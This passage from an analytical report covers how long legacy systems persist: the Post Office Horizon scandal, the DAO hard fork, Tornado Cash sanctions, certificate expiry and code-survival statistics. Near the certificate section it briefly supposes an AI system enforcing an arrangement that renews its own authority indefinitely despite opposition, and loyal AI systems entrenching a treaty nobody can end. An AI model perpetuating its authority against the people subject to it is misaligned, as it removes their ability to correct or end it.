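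Political pressure has worked best on parts that crews can replace one at a time. IBM finished only one segment of the Advanced Automation System, the communications equipment, which was also the least complex. The current programme has replaced about half of the copper lines, while the automation software has no completion date. Unlike the lines, the software has to work with the radars, radios and flight plans all at once, which takes longer to achieve than public attention usually lasts. For 11 major projects that GAO reviewed in 2024, the FAA expected to take an average of 12 years and 8 months to finish installing the new equipment, longer than three presidential terms.

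## The Post Office Horizon system

Controllers know within seconds when a radar feed fails, but faults in Horizon, the accounting system in British post offices, were harder to spot because they looked like theft by the people using it. For about 15 years, the state-owned Post Office treated Horizon's figures as proof that money was missing, and courts convicted hundreds of people based on those figures. The Post Office stopped these prosecutions in 2015 and Parliament quashed most of the convictions in 2024, but the branches still use Horizon.

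### How a branch came to owe money

Most British post offices are small businesses, often shops, whose owners run a counter for the Post Office. These sub-postmasters handle cash that belongs to the Post Office, so somebody has to work out how much each of them should be holding. Horizon has done this since 1999. The British firm ICL, which became part of the Japanese company Fujitsu, developed it. Staff enter each sale on a touchscreen and the software does the accounts in the background, according to Computer Weekly's *Post Office Horizon scandal explained*. The basic sum is simple:

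Shortfall = (opening cash + cash in − cash out) − cash counted

In 2015 a Horizon fault at Dalmellington in Scotland turned one £8,000 transfer of cash into four. A fault of this kind can create a shortfall on screen when no money is missing. Suppose a branch opens the month with £10,000, takes in £6,000 from customers, pays out £9,000 and receives an £8,000 delivery of banknotes. It should hold £15,000, and the sub-postmaster counts that amount. But if Horizon records the delivery four times, it calculates that the branch should hold £39,000 and shows a shortfall of £24,000.

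With paper accounts, a sub-postmaster could trace a discrepancy to its cause. Horizon made that much harder because Fujitsu held the detailed records. At the end of each accounting period, she had to declare her accounts correct before she could start the next one. If Horizon showed a shortfall, she could pay it or ask the Post Office to collect it later, but the screen had no option to dispute it.

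The long-standing contract made sub-postmasters liable for losses caused by their own "negligence, carelessness or error", and for any losses their assistants caused. That wording did not make them responsible for software faults. But the Post Office usually treated a shortfall itself as evidence of carelessness or dishonesty, and demanded that the sub-postmaster pay it.

### From a shortfall to a conviction

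If a sub-postmaster couldn't pay a shortfall and reported it, the Post Office could suspend her and pursue her for the debt. If she instead declared that the cash was there so that she could open the next morning, she committed false accounting, and the next audit would expose her. The Post Office could then prosecute her without involving the police or the Crown Prosecution Service. Many sub-postmasters pleaded guilty to false accounting to have a theft charge dropped, so no court examined the figures in their cases.

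Prosecutors secured over 700 convictions of sub-postmasters between 2000 and 2015, according to Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age*. *Post Office names Fujitsu's replacements to run scandal-hit Horizon system* (Wise, 2026) puts the total at around 1,000 people across the UK from 1999. The totals differ partly because other prosecutors, including those in Scotland, brought some of the cases. The public inquiry's first report found that the scandal had affected at least 10,000 people. It also found a "real possibility" that the scandal had caused 13 suicides, according to Computer Weekly's *What will the Post Office scandal bring in 2026?*

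A system can produce many false accusations while seeming reliable to nearly everyone who uses it. The Post Office's tender *Horizon Replacement Services* gives the current scale as 11,500 branches and 9 million customer sessions a week. If one session in a million left a wrong entry in the accounts, there would be about 470 wrong entries a year, but a typical branch would see one only about every 25 years. A sub-postmaster who called for help would seem like an exception, and many remember the helpline telling them that nobody else had the problem.

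The fault rate alone is also weak evidence of whether a particular shortfall is real. If staff at another 470 branches stole money each year, half of all shortfalls would be false (leaving aside honest counting mistakes), even though Horizon had handled 99.9999% of sessions correctly. A court would need to know how often shortfalls had innocent causes, and the Post Office was best placed to find out.

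### The presumption that computers work

Until 2000, anyone who wanted to use a computer record as evidence in an English or Welsh criminal court had to satisfy section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984. They had to show there was no reason to think improper use had made the record inaccurate. They also had to show that the computer was working properly at the time, or that any fault had not affected the record.

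The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended abolishing this test in 1997. Since 2000 the courts have instead presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains that if the defendant can show that the software may have been faulty, the prosecution has to prove that it was working.

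It was hard for a sub-postmaster to get the burden of proof moved to the prosecution. She needed evidence from the error logs and the list of known faults, which were held by the Post Office, as prosecutor, and its supplier, Fujitsu, and she had to know enough to ask for it. A captain in the fishing treaty example would face the same difficulty if the program had counted his catch twice and only its operators could read the logs.

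The Post Office argued for the change in its response to the Law Commission's consultation, according to Solicitors Journal. *The legal rule that computers are presumed to be operating correctly*, published by Bentham's Gaze, describes how the Post Office then relied on the new presumption in its prosecutions.

But the old test might not have protected many of these people. Before Horizon, some branches used an accounting program called Capture, and the Criminal Cases Review Commission, which investigates possible miscarriages of justice, is reviewing about 30 prosecutions that relied on it. Those prosecutions date from the 1990s, when section 69 still applied. Neither rule would have come into play when a defendant pleaded guilty. The presumption made a weak case easier to win, but the Post Office could still have investigated shortfalls properly and told defendants about known faults.

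### What the High Court found

Computer Weekly published the stories of seven sub-postmasters in 2009. A decade later more than 500 sub-postmasters, led by Alan Bates, took the Post Office to the High Court. In his first judgment in *Bates v Post Office*, on the contracts, in March 2019, Mr Justice Fraser ruled that the Post Office owed sub-postmasters a duty of good faith, and that signing the accounts did not bind them to a figure they had disputed by calling the helpline.

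His second judgment, in December 2019, dealt with the software. He found that bugs in Horizon could cause false shortfalls and had done so many times. He called the original version, in use until 2010, "not remotely robust". The online version that replaced it was only slightly better, but the version introduced in 2017 was a considerable improvement.

He also found that Fujitsu's staff could add, change or delete transactions in a branch's accounts without the sub-postmaster knowing. In the original version of Horizon, an added transaction could look as though the branch had entered it. For years the Post Office had denied that such remote access was possible, which allowed prosecutors to argue that if nobody else could alter the accounts, somebody in the branch must have taken the money.

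The Post Office fought to avoid these findings. After the first judgment it accused the judge of bias and asked him to step down, then tried and failed to appeal. It settled in December 2019 for £57.75 million. Lord Beamish, who has campaigned for the sub-postmasters since he was an MP, told the House of Lords that the Post Office had spent over £100 million of public money on its defence, according to Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026).

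### How the convictions ended

The settlement left the convictions standing, since a civil court can't quash them. The Court of Appeal overturned 39 of them on 23 April 2021 (GB News, *'Sums this country up'*). But the appeals went slowly, and many people did not want to face a court again. Interest in the case grew sharply in January 2024, when ITV broadcast a drama about it.

That May, Parliament passed the Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Act. It quashed convictions, without anyone having to appeal, for offences such as theft, fraud or false accounting allegedly committed between September 1996 and December 2018 by people working in post offices that used Horizon. It left out cases that the Court of Appeal had already decided. The Act covered England, Wales and Northern Ireland, and the Scottish Parliament passed its own version. Ministers accepted that the Act would also clear some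 guilty people, because checking each case would have taken years. Lloyd (2026) reports in *Post Office scandal* that by October 2026 the authorities had settled 87% of compensation claims and the redress had passed £1.7 billion.

The false results and the software lasted for different reasons. A conviction stays in force until a court or Parliament removes it, whatever happens to the program that supplied the evidence. When the Post Office replaced the original Horizon in 2010, the earlier convictions stood and new prosecutions continued for five years. Capture, an earlier program, went out of use around the time Horizon arrived, but the first Capture conviction was only just reaching the Court of Appeal in March 2026, and the Post Office was opposing the appeal. The defendant had died, and her elderly husband was waiting for the result.

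The law, the contracts and the Post Office's refusal to admit error kept those results in force. Enforcement ended once courts and Parliament had rejected them, although the software kept running. Until late 2024, the Post Office's contract required Fujitsu to support court cases and prosecutions. The Post Office dropped those duties from the next extension but kept buying maintenance for the system.

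### Why the branches still use Horizon

The Post Office has been trying to leave Horizon for over a decade. In 2015 an MP said it planned to replace the system with one from IBM. A year later its chairman, Tim Parker, warned of "considerable risk" in changing systems. Since deciding to replace Horizon, the Post Office has spent more than £600 million on keeping it, according to a BBC investigation reported in Asian Trader's *Post Office paid Fujitsu over £600m*. The 1999 contract left the rights to the core software with Fujitsu, so the Post Office couldn't simply take the code and hire someone else to maintain it.

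After losing in court, the Post Office began building its own replacement for Horizon, called New Branch IT. The project was supposed to cost £200 million over three years and finish by March 2024. The estimate rose to as much as £2 billion, according to Asian Trader's *Post Office renews Fujitsu deal; Scandal's oldest victim slams 'paltry' compensation*. Reviewers called the project "unachievable", and the Post Office abandoned it.

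The latest one-year extension with Fujitsu costs £41 million. By the replacement formula, a new system that cost nothing to run would pay for itself in about five years at the original price, but would take nearly 50 years at £2 billion. This calculation leaves out the harm that false shortfalls cause and the value of regaining sub-postmasters' trust, which are the strongest reasons to replace Horizon.

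While the project slipped, the Post Office kept extending the contract. In 2021 it extended the agreement to March 2024, with an option for another year. Later extensions took it to March 2026 and then to March 2027. The extension to March 2026 included £21 million for work on technical debt. The contract's total value, originally about £847 million, has reached £2.48 billion, including adjustments for inflation.

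The Post Office's *1 Year Extension of the Horizon Services Agreement* (2025) gives its reasons for staying with Fujitsu. Horizon combines five systems, covering banking, mail, shop sales, government services and financial products, in one block of code written in outdated languages. Another supplier would need Fujitsu's know-how, and the Post Office would have to pay both companies during the handover.

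These difficulties are real, but the Post Office had a reason to stress them. Procurement law let it extend the contract without competition only if technical or economic obstacles prevented a change of supplier and the extension added no more than half the original price. The Post Office measured each extension separately, so the latest counted as an increase of only 4.8%. In the same notice in which it ruled out a simple handover, the Post Office said it was already looking for a company to take over Horizon. A handover was therefore possible with enough time, but the Post Office had started too late to complete one before the contract ran out.

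In 2026 the Post Office chose the consultancy Accenture to run Horizon until a replacement is ready. Accenture is to take on Fujitsu's knowledge, working methods and some of its key people, according to the Post Office's *Horizon Replacement Programme*. By August the Post Office had also signed contracts with OneView Commerce for new counter software and with Escher for a component that lets staff set up new kinds of transaction. It plans to introduce the counter software in phases, but its *All suppliers now in place for Horizon replacement programme* gives no dates.

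Fujitsu's contract now runs to 31 March 2027, and the Post Office has said it may need another 6 to 12 months. The contract to run Horizon and move it out of its data centres was planned to run to June 2031 and could be extended to June 2033, according to TechRadar's *Post Office confirms end of in-house NBIT system*. If the Post Office used all of that time, Horizon would have been in service for 34 years, including 18 after the Post Office stopped prosecuting people over Horizon shortfalls. Computer Weekly reports that the system still produces discrepancies in branch accounts.

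### The presumption in late 2026

The legal presumption has also outlasted the convictions it helped produce. In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on whether to change the presumption, and it closed the consultation that April. By September 2026 it had not published the promised summary of responses.

In March 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, proposed an amendment to the Victims and Courts Bill that would have abolished the presumption. It would have let a court admit computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody reasonably could, or if the court was satisfied that it was reliable. According to Parallel Parliament, she withdrew the amendment after discussions with the minister, Baroness Levitt, who preferred to deal with the problem through the rules of criminal procedure. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2)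 Rules 2026* (2026), most of which took effect on 5 October, did not change the parts on expert and hearsay evidence, so the presumption still appears to apply.

The government is cautious about reform, much like the owner of a legacy system on which too many other things depend. Prosecutors use computer evidence in fraud and rape cases and in huge numbers of driving cases, and a strict new test could delay them all. The ministry has suggested limiting any reform to evidence that software generates, including evidence from AI, and excluding text messages, photographs and breathalyser readings. Other countries already have stricter rules. Lord Arbuthnot, another long-standing campaigner for the sub-postmasters, told the Lords that France requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, that Germany requires systems to pass formal tests, and that criminal courts in both countries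 continue to function.

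## Code that cannot be changed and certificates that expire

Nobody at the Post Office planned to keep Horizon for 27 years, but some designers do decide in advance how long a system should last. Programmers can publish code on a blockchain so that nobody, including themselves, can edit it later. Web browser makers instead require certificates, the files that prove a website's identity, to expire on a fixed date, after which the site's operator needs new ones.

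### Who keeps a smart contract running

A blockchain is a shared record of transactions, with copies on many independent computers. On Ethereum, one of the largest, the record also holds programs called smart contracts. For example, a club's contract might collect money from the members and release it once most of them vote for a purchase. Anyone can trigger a contract by sending it a transaction. The computers that check the record then all run the same steps and should get the same answer.

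*Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (Willett, 2024), a US appeals court ruling, distinguishes mutable smart contracts, which someone manages and can change, from immutable ones, which nobody can alter or remove. Developers can make a mutable contract immutable by giving up their control, but they can never regain it.

Users pay a fee in ether, Ethereum's currency, for each transaction they send, and a complicated contract costs more to use than a simple one. Part of the fee goes to validators, who check transactions and add them to the record in blocks. Validators also receive newly created ether, but each has to put up a large deposit and can lose some of it for cheating. In 2016 people called miners did this job, using powerful computers that raced to solve puzzles.

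This pay has value only while people want ether. If its price fell to zero, copies of every contract would survive on old disks, but nobody would have a financial reason to run them.

### The DAO

The DAO ("decentralised autonomous organisation") was an investment fund without managers. People sent ether to a smart contract in return for tokens and could vote on what to fund. By late May 2016 it had raised about 11.5 million ether, according to *Revisiting “The DAO”*, a study by the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX. That was worth about $150 million and was about 14% of all ether in existence.

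A member could split off from the fund and take a share of the ether into a new "child" fund. The code for this mistakenly sent the ether before it updated the member's balance (Osterrieder, 2025). An attacker wrote a program that requested another split each time it received a payment. Suppose a member is due 100 ether. The contract reads a balance of 100 and sends the ether. The member's program immediately requests another split, and the contract sends another 100 because it has not yet reduced the balance. After 30 rounds the member has 3,000 ether. If the contract had updated the balance before sending the ether, the balance would have been zero at the second request.

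On 17 June 2016 the attacker took about 3.6 million ether in this way. The Block's *Here's how Ethereum's governance was reshaped after The DAO attack* puts its value at the time at approximately $50 million. In an open letter, someone claiming to be the attacker argued that the money was rightfully theirs because the code offered the extra ether as a reward for splitting, as Fortune's *Blockchain VC Fund Hacked* (2016) reported. This argument was awkward for The DAO's supporters because the fund was supposed to run on the principle that "code is law".

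The attacker had to wait some weeks before moving the ether out of the child fund. Meanwhile, a group of volunteers used the same flaw to take about 8.1 million of the remaining ether into safekeeping. Developers also proposed a software update that would have blocked the attacker's transactions, but they dropped it within days because it had a serious flaw.

That left a "hard fork", a change to the network's rules that computers running the old software won't accept. Wilcke (2016) published the plan on 15 July in *To fork or not to fork*. At block 1,920,000, the new software would move all the ether in The DAO and its child funds to a recovery contract, which would pay token holders 1 ether for every 100 tokens. An online poll, with votes weighted by each voter's ether holdings, would decide whether Geth, a widely used Ethereum program, made this change by default.

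The fork went ahead five days later. In *Hard Fork Completed*, Buterin (2016), who created Ethereum, reported that roughly 85% of miners were on the new version. He also explained how to stay on the old version, which took one extra setting when starting the program.

Some people stayed with the old version, now called Ethereum Classic, which kept the attacker's withdrawals. Exchanges soon began trading its currency, at one point for about a third of the price of ether, so miners could earn money by running it. In November 2017, BitMEX estimated that the attacker still controlled about $60 million there, more than the original haul had been worth. By then, token holders on the main chain had recovered 97% of the ether.

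The attack is still on record in both versions of Ethereum's ledger, although Fortune (2016) described the fork as essentially rewriting the ledger. The developers overrode the result of The DAO's code by moving the money, without editing the code itself. The stored code survived, but only the people who chose Ethereum Classic kept the rule that it decides who owns the ether. DuPont (2017), in a chapter on The DAO's governance, found that people settled the crisis by arguing and negotiating through their existing ties, much as they would have in any other organisation.

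A smaller theft would be hard to reverse this way. The DAO held a seventh of all ether, so a large part of the community had money at stake, and the waiting period gave them about a month to act. A thief who took 500 ether and sold it the same afternoon would probably have kept the proceeds.

The fishing treaty's signatories could put the quotas in a contract whose code cannot be changed. If most of them later wanted higher limits, they could switch to software with new quotas, while a minority kept running the old version. A boat's limit in practice would then depend on which version the fuel depots used.

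### Tornado Cash

A majority of Ethereum's miners could overrule a contract, but a government's power over one is less clear. The US Treasury tested that power when it tried to stop people from using Tornado Cash.

Ethereum's transactions are public, so anyone who connects an address to a person can follow that person's money. Tornado Cash is a set of contracts, first uploaded in 2019, that hides where money came from. A user pays 100 ether into a pool, receives a password and later uses it to withdraw 100 ether to a new address. An observer can easily match the withdrawal to the deposit if the pool has only one user, but if 50 people have each paid in 100 ether, a guess has a 1 in 50 chance of being right.

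At first the developers could update the pools, but in 2020 they permanently gave up control of at least 20 contracts in a public ceremony with more than 1,100 participants. Willett describes one user who wanted to donate to Ukraine's war effort without attracting Russian hackers, and North Korean hackers who used the pools to launder stolen money.

In August 2022 the US Treasury put Tornado Cash on its sanctions list, which barred Americans from dealing with it. The listing covered the project's website and 37 of its contracts, and a revised listing that November covered 53 Ethereum addresses. The Treasury accused Tornado Cash of helping to launder more than $7 billion, including $455 million stolen by a hacking group backed by the North Korean government, according to Reuters' *US scraps sanctions on Tornado Cash*.

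Five weeks after the first sanctions, Ethereum's developers and users replaced the miners with validators, and the pools kept working as before. The pools' creators could no longer change the pools' code, but other people had rewritten the software that ran it and taken care not to break old contracts.

Six users sued the Treasury and won on appeal in November 2024. The law lets the president block property in which a foreigner has an interest, and the judges held that property must be something a person can own. Nobody can change the pools, remove them or keep anyone out of them, so the judges concluded that nobody can own them. They also noted that the sanctions did not stop the North Koreans from withdrawing their money. The lower court had compared the contracts to vending machines, but the appeals court replied that a vending machine has an owner, as Venable's *A Legal Whirlwind Settles*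 (2025) explains.

The Treasury did not appeal. It lifted the sanctions in March 2025, saying that it was using its own discretion. The ruling may protect few other projects, according to the law firm BCLP's *Fifth Circuit rules OFAC cannot sanction Tornado Cash*, because many of them keep some control over their code. A government can therefore hold developers to account for what their code does if they keep the power to repair a flaw like The DAO's, but nobody can fix the flaw if they give that power up.

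The code of the pools will last as long as people run Ethereum, but the privacy it offers is much more fragile. If sanctions scared away 49 of a pool's 50 users, the contract would still accept and correctly pay out the last user's money, but anyone could trace it. Many users also rely on "relayers", third parties who pay the withdrawal fee for them, because sending ether to a fresh address to cover the fee would leave a trail. The developers were also within reach of the law. Dutch authorities arrested Alexey Pertsev, and US prosecutors charged Roman Storm and Roman Semenov.

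Validators could have done more than the Treasury did. They take turns adding blocks, one every 12 seconds. If nine in ten had refused to include Tornado Cash transactions, a user would still have waited only about two minutes, on average, for a willing validator's turn. But if most validators had also rejected any block that contained such a transaction, nobody could have used the pools. The abandoned update against The DAO's attacker would have worked similarly.

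### Certificates and the O2 outage

When someone visits a bank's website, the site sends the browser a certificate, a file in which a company called a certificate authority vouches that the site's encryption key belongs to that web address. The browser checks the authority's signature and the dates on which the certificate is valid. If the certificate expired yesterday, the visitor sees a warning, even if nothing else about the site has changed.

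*Ballot SC081v3* (2025) makes the case for expiry dates. It is a rule change by the CA/Browser Forum, the group of certificate authorities and browser makers that sets the industry's standards. A certificate is accurate when the authority issues it but can become false later. For example, a company that sells its web address with eleven months left on its certificate could impersonate the new owner.

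The authority can cancel a certificate early, but this works badly. Somebody has to report the problem, authorities do not always act within the required time, and browsers have to check each certificate's status with an outside service that may be slow or wrong. Expiry works even if nobody notices the problem, since the browser only has to compare the expiry date with the current date.

Expiry also causes trouble when an operator doesn't know about the date. At 4:30am on 6 December 2018, a certificate expired in software from the Swedish company Ericsson that O2, a British mobile network, used to manage its customers' connections, and the software failed. According to *O2 network outage* (2019), a report by the telecoms regulator Ofcom, all of O2's 25 million direct customers were affected and at times couldn't use mobile data, make calls or receive messages. The outage lasted almost 23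 hours.

Ericsson said the fault was in two versions of its software used by customers in several countries (*Ericsson working to restore O2 services in the UK*, IT-Online, 2018). *Expired certificates to blame in O2 outage* (Daffron and Quantrill, 2018) reports that the fault affected more than 11 countries, including Japan. Every copy of a version had the same expiry date, so a spare machine running the same software would have failed at the same time as the main one.

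O2 could not install a new certificate as a website's operator can, because Ericsson's programmers had written the certificate into the software. Nobody had told O2 this, and its tests of new software were not designed to find such a mistake. It took around 12 hours to identify a fix. Running the software with its clock set a year or two ahead might have exposed the fault, but Ofcom decided that O2 could not reasonably have done more and had not broken the rules. Ofcom now asks networks how they keep track of the certificates in their systems.

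### From 398 days to 47

The same forum wrote the industry's first common rules, which let a certificate last 60 months. The limit has fallen several times since. When certificate authorities refused to accept shorter lifetimes in 2020, Apple imposed a 398-day limit on its own (Ristić 2025, *Certificate lifetimes to shrink to just forty-seven days*). The authorities had to comply, since few sites would pay for a certificate that iPhones reject.

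Apple later proposed cutting the limit to 47 days, and this time there was little resistance. In the April 2025 vote, 25 authorities were in favour and five abstained. All four browser makers, Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla, voted yes. The limit fell to 200 days on 15 March 2026 (Hicks, in *47-Day TLS Certificates*). It will drop to 100 days in March 2027 and to 47 in March 2029, according to the security researcher Scott Helme in *Shorter certificates are coming*.

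Many sites already renew their certificates more often than the rules require. According to *Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans*, the free certificate authority Let's Encrypt has issued 90-day certificates since 2015. It already offers six-day certificates and plans to cut the maximum to 45 days by February 2028.

A shorter limit means that certificates would run out sooner if renewals stopped everywhere at once, for instance because the authorities had all shut down. Suppose every certificate has the maximum life of L days and the expiry dates are evenly spread. After t days, the share that has lapsed is

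t / L

so half have lapsed after L/2 days. That is about 24 days under a 47-day limit, compared with 199 days under the 398-day limit.

Most careful operators renew early. *From 90 to 45*, published by ISRG, the non-profit organisation behind Let's Encrypt, describes renewal about two-thirds of the way through a certificate's life as acceptable. If everyone did that with certificates valid for L days, the certificates in use when renewals stopped would have between L/3 and L days left, and half would expire within 2L/3 days.

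| Maximum life | In force from | Half lapsed, expiry dates evenly spread | Half lapsed, everyone renews at two-thirds | All lapsed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 398 days | 2020 | 199 days | 265 days | 398 days |
| 200 days | March 2026 | 100 days | 133 days | 200 days |
| 100 days | March 2027 | 50 days | 67 days | 100 days |
| 47 days | March 2029 | 24 days | 31 days | 47 days |

Renewing early gains about a week under the 47-day limit, but nothing postpones the date in the last column. On that date, the websites' files would be intact and their servers still running, but browsers would warn visitors away from every site. By contrast, the IRS's tax software got through a whole filing season after the agency lost nearly a third of its technology staff.

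A short limit on certificate lifetimes can also lead site operators to stop using certificates altogether. TWCA, a Taiwanese certificate authority, abstained from the vote because it feared that sites unable to automate their renewals might give up encryption, according to AppViewX's *CA/Browser Forum and 47 Days*. Browsers show a milder warning for an unencrypted site than for one with an expired certificate, so an operator struggling with renewals could make the site look safer by dropping encryption, even though the site would then be less safe.

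### The year 2000

Owners of old software all over the world had to repair it before 2000 because programmers had saved memory by storing years as two digits. In 2000, a program working out the age of someone born in 1960 would subtract 60 from 00 and get −60. Owners who had put off upkeep for decades all faced this same deadline, which nobody had planned. In 1999 the US Commerce Department put the cost of repairs in the United States at about $100 billion. Some programmers used a cheap repair that made the software read 00 to 19 as 2000 to 2019, which only postponed the fault until 2020.

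Very little broke on 1 January 2000, and people have argued ever since about whether the money spent on preparing for it was wasted. The economist John Quiggin noted that countries and small firms that had done little also had few serious problems. Defenders of the spending reply that so little broke because of the repairs, and that late starters benefited from fixes suppliers had already made for other customers. There were some real failures, such as a hospital program in Sheffield that miscalculated mothers' ages and gave more than 150 pregnant women the wrong risk of Down's syndrome. Quiggin's comparison suggests that many organisations could have waited and repaired whatever failed. Waiting would have been unwise for a bank or a tax agency, which might have had to correct millions of accounts at once.

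### Choosing what should lapse

The year 2000 problem forced owners to act because they couldn't move the date. Anyone setting up an arrangement could build in such a date on purpose, and its effect would depend on what expired. Suppose the fishing treaty's fuel permits last 47 days. If the agency that issues them collapsed and the depots still demanded valid permits, the whole fleet would be stuck in port within seven weeks, including the boats that had kept to their quotas. Suppose instead that the permits are permanent, but the program's power to cancel them lapses unless the signatories vote to renew it every five years. If they stopped voting, the boats could eventually fish without limits.

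An expiry date gives people a say only if a person has to approve the renewal. ISRG advises website operators not to renew certificates by hand, and the move to 47-day certificates is partly meant to encourage automation. If an AI system enforcing an arrangement could renew its own authority automatically, it might do so every 47 days for centuries. The arrangement would then expire if the system broke down, but not if everyone living under it opposed it.

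The signatories would also have to stop anyone from removing the expiry date. Web certificates stop working after their expiry date because browsers check it, and a few companies decide what browsers check. If those companies dropped the check, every lapsed certificate would work again.

Founders who instead wanted a treaty that nobody could end might write it into an immutable contract with no expiry date. They would still need validators to run the contract and depots to carry it out, and most of Ethereum's miners took only about a month to agree to overrule The DAO. The founders could avoid depending on people's agreement only if loyal AI systems did both jobs, as in the institution Finnveden and colleagues describe.

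## What survival statistics say about old code and old systems

A contract that nobody can edit keeps the same code for as long as people run its network. It can still age, because its users' needs change. In *Software Aging* (1994), the computer scientist Parnas described his first software product, which he built in 1960. He believed it would still do its job perfectly if he could find a Bendix computer to run it on. But nobody would have used it by 1994, because people had come to expect menus and instant responses.

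Researchers have since measured how quickly programs become harder to change and how long individual lines of code survive. Old lines are less likely to be edited than new ones, which seems at first to support the idea that an enforcing system would entrench itself.

### Two ways to age

Meir Lehman, who worked in IBM's research division, proposed several laws of software evolution from 1974 onwards. The first, as Rickard quotes it in *Laws of Software Evolution*, is that a program that reflects some part of the outside world has to keep changing or it becomes less and less useful, until its owner decides that a replacement would be cheaper. The second is that a changing program grows more complex unless somebody works to simplify it.

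These laws are generalisations from experience. Lehman made an exception for programs whose complete specification is fixed in advance, which programmers can prove correct. In the fishing treaty example, the exception could cover the code that takes a majority vote among three copies, but not the code that decides whether a cod counts as wild.

Parnas blamed aging on "lack of movement", when owners fail to update a program, and on "ignorant surgery", when they let people who don't understand its design change it. Suppose the treaty program's designers assume that every boat has one owner. Years later, a programmer who doesn't know this has to allow for shared boats and enters each one twice. Anyone counting the fleet must then know both the original design and the exception. After enough of these patches, neither the designers nor the people who wrote the patches understand the program.

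Parnas also mentioned systems in which each repair introduced, on average, more than one new fault. Suppose a repair introduces r new faults on average. Clearing one fault, and all the faults that follow from repairing it, then takes an average of

1 / (1 − r)

repairs. That is two repairs if r is 0.5 and ten if r is 0.9. Once r reaches 1 there is no limit, and Parnas thought that owners in this position often had to abandon the product or at least stop fixing it.

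Parnas thought designers could slow software aging by keeping the parts most likely to change in a small, separate piece of the code, but not prevent it, because they would have to predict every change anyone would later want. Hanson's account of software rot is similar, but neither of them measured how fast software ages.

### Fifteen years of changes to a telephone switch

Eick, Graves and colleagues (1999), in *Does Code Decay?*, had an unusually complete history of a program that ran telephone exchanges. The program was about 15 years old, and more than 10,000 programmers had worked on its 100 million lines of source code. The study examined one subsystem of about 2,500 files, for which the records listed some 130,000 edits.

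The researchers called code decayed if it was harder to change than it should be, which is close to what this report calls software rot. They could not observe that directly, so they looked for symptoms. One symptom, the share of changes that required editing more than one file, rose from under 2% in 1989 to over 5% in 1996.

The program's internal divisions also weakened. In 1988 it had two separate groups of modules, one of 11 and one of 26, and changing a module usually required changes to others only within the same group. Eick and colleagues mapped the modules, placing those that were often changed together close to each other, and compared the distance between the groups with the spread inside them. The ratio fell from 6.4 in 1988 to 3.8 a year later and 3.6 by 1996. New features the designers had not expected may have caused this. For example, designers of such systems had often assumed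 that a customer's telephone stays in one place, which was no longer true once mobile phones arrived.

Past changes predicted faults better than age did. The best model predicted a module's future faults from the number, size and dates of its past changes, and adding the module's size or complexity did not improve the prediction. A year-old change counted a little under half as much as a new one, and a three-year-old change counted about a tenth as much. In a weaker model, code that was a year older than otherwise similar code had about two-thirds as many faults.

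This is decent evidence that software rot is real, though the subsystem's growth could explain part of the increase in multi-file changes. The rot was also slow. About 95% of changes in 1996 still touched a single file, and Eick and colleagues found no dramatic, widespread decay in a successful product that was still getting new features. A product that had lost most of its programmers might have done much worse.

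### How long a line of code lasts

In *Software evolution*, Spinellis, Louridas and Kechagia (2021) measured the lifetimes of individual lines of code in 89 open-source projects. Every project had at least ten years of history, with changes in at least 85% of weeks. Programmers had added 290 million lines to these projects and removed or changed 207 million.

Many lines were still in place when the data ended, so their full lifetimes were unknown. Leaving them out would make code look much less durable than it is. The usual solution is the Kaplan–Meier method, which calculates what share of the lines still under observation survives each period, then multiplies the shares. Suppose programmers add 1,000 lines and remove 200 within a year of adding them, so 80% survive. Another 300 are only a year old when the records stop, which leaves 500 to follow. If programmers remove 100 of those in the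 second year, 80% survive again, and the two-year estimate is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%.

By this method, half the lines in the median project lasted at least 2.37 years. In a quarter of the projects, half the lines lasted more than 4.25 years.

Spinellis and colleagues then fitted a Weibull curve to each project, which describes how the hazard rate changes with age:

h(t) = (k/λ)(t/λ)^(k−1)

Here h is the hazard of a programmer changing or deleting the line, t is the line's age, and λ stretches or compresses the time scale. The hazard is constant if k is 1, rises with age if k is above 1, as it does for a bearing that wears out, and falls with age if k is below 1. The share of lines that reach age t unchanged is e^(−(t/λ)^k).

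The fitted k was below 1 in all 89 projects, with a median of 0.52. That median and the median life of 2.37 years give a λ of about 4.8 years. The table compares the resulting curve with a constant-hazard curve that has the same median life.

| Age of line | Hazard of change or deletion, per year | Share still unchanged | Share still unchanged if the hazard were constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 23% | 64% | 75% |
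| 5 years | 11% | 36% | 23% |
| 10 years | 8% | 23% | 5% |
| 20 years | 5% | 12% | 0.3% |

A ten-year-old line of code faces about a third of the risk that a one-year-old line does. More new lines disappear early than would if the risk stayed constant, but far more also reach old age.

Even so, this hazard doesn't fall fast enough to make anything last indefinitely. With k at 0.52, it falls by 28% each time a line's age doubles. If the curve still holds at ages that few of these projects have reached, a ten-year-old line has a 53% chance of reaching 20 unchanged, and a 20-year-old line has a 40% chance of reaching 40. MacAskill's "lock-in escape velocity" would require the hazard to fall by about half with each doubling. A regime whose hazard fell only as fast as that of a line of code would be less likely to survive each doubling of its age than the one before.

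### What counts as the end of a line

In this study, a line of code ended when a programmer deleted it or changed anything except its spacing. By this strict test, changing a tax rate from 20% to 22% ends the line, even though people still have to pay the tax. Renaming a variable can end hundreds of lines without altering any rule. Spinellis and colleagues partly addressed this by repeating the analysis on single words and symbols, which had a median life of 2.9 years.

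Gurov (June 2026) tried to separate real deletions from moves and rewrites in *Code Lifespan Survival Analysis (CLSA)*. The study covered 120 projects in TypeScript, a language common in web applications, to which programmers had added 32.5 million lines. Gurov's software compared each missing line with the new lines in the same batch of changes. It recorded a move if an identical line appeared in another file, and a rewrite if it found a sufficiently similar line. It classified 8.3 million apparent deletions this way, 1.8 million as moves and 6.5 million as rewrites.

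The June paper put the median life of a line of code at about 3.7 years and described a "stabilize-or-die" phase at around 96 days. *Mismeasuring the Life of a Line of Code* (Gurov, November 2026) reanalysed the same data and showed that both results were mistaken. The 3.7-year figure came from treating each rewritten line as if it had left the study, so it estimates how long a line would last if nobody rewrote code. The 96-day figure was the median life of lines that programmers had already deleted, so it leaves out every line that survived. The risk of deletion falls steadily with age, and there is no threshold after which a line is safe.

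| What ends a line's life | Median life in the TypeScript projects |
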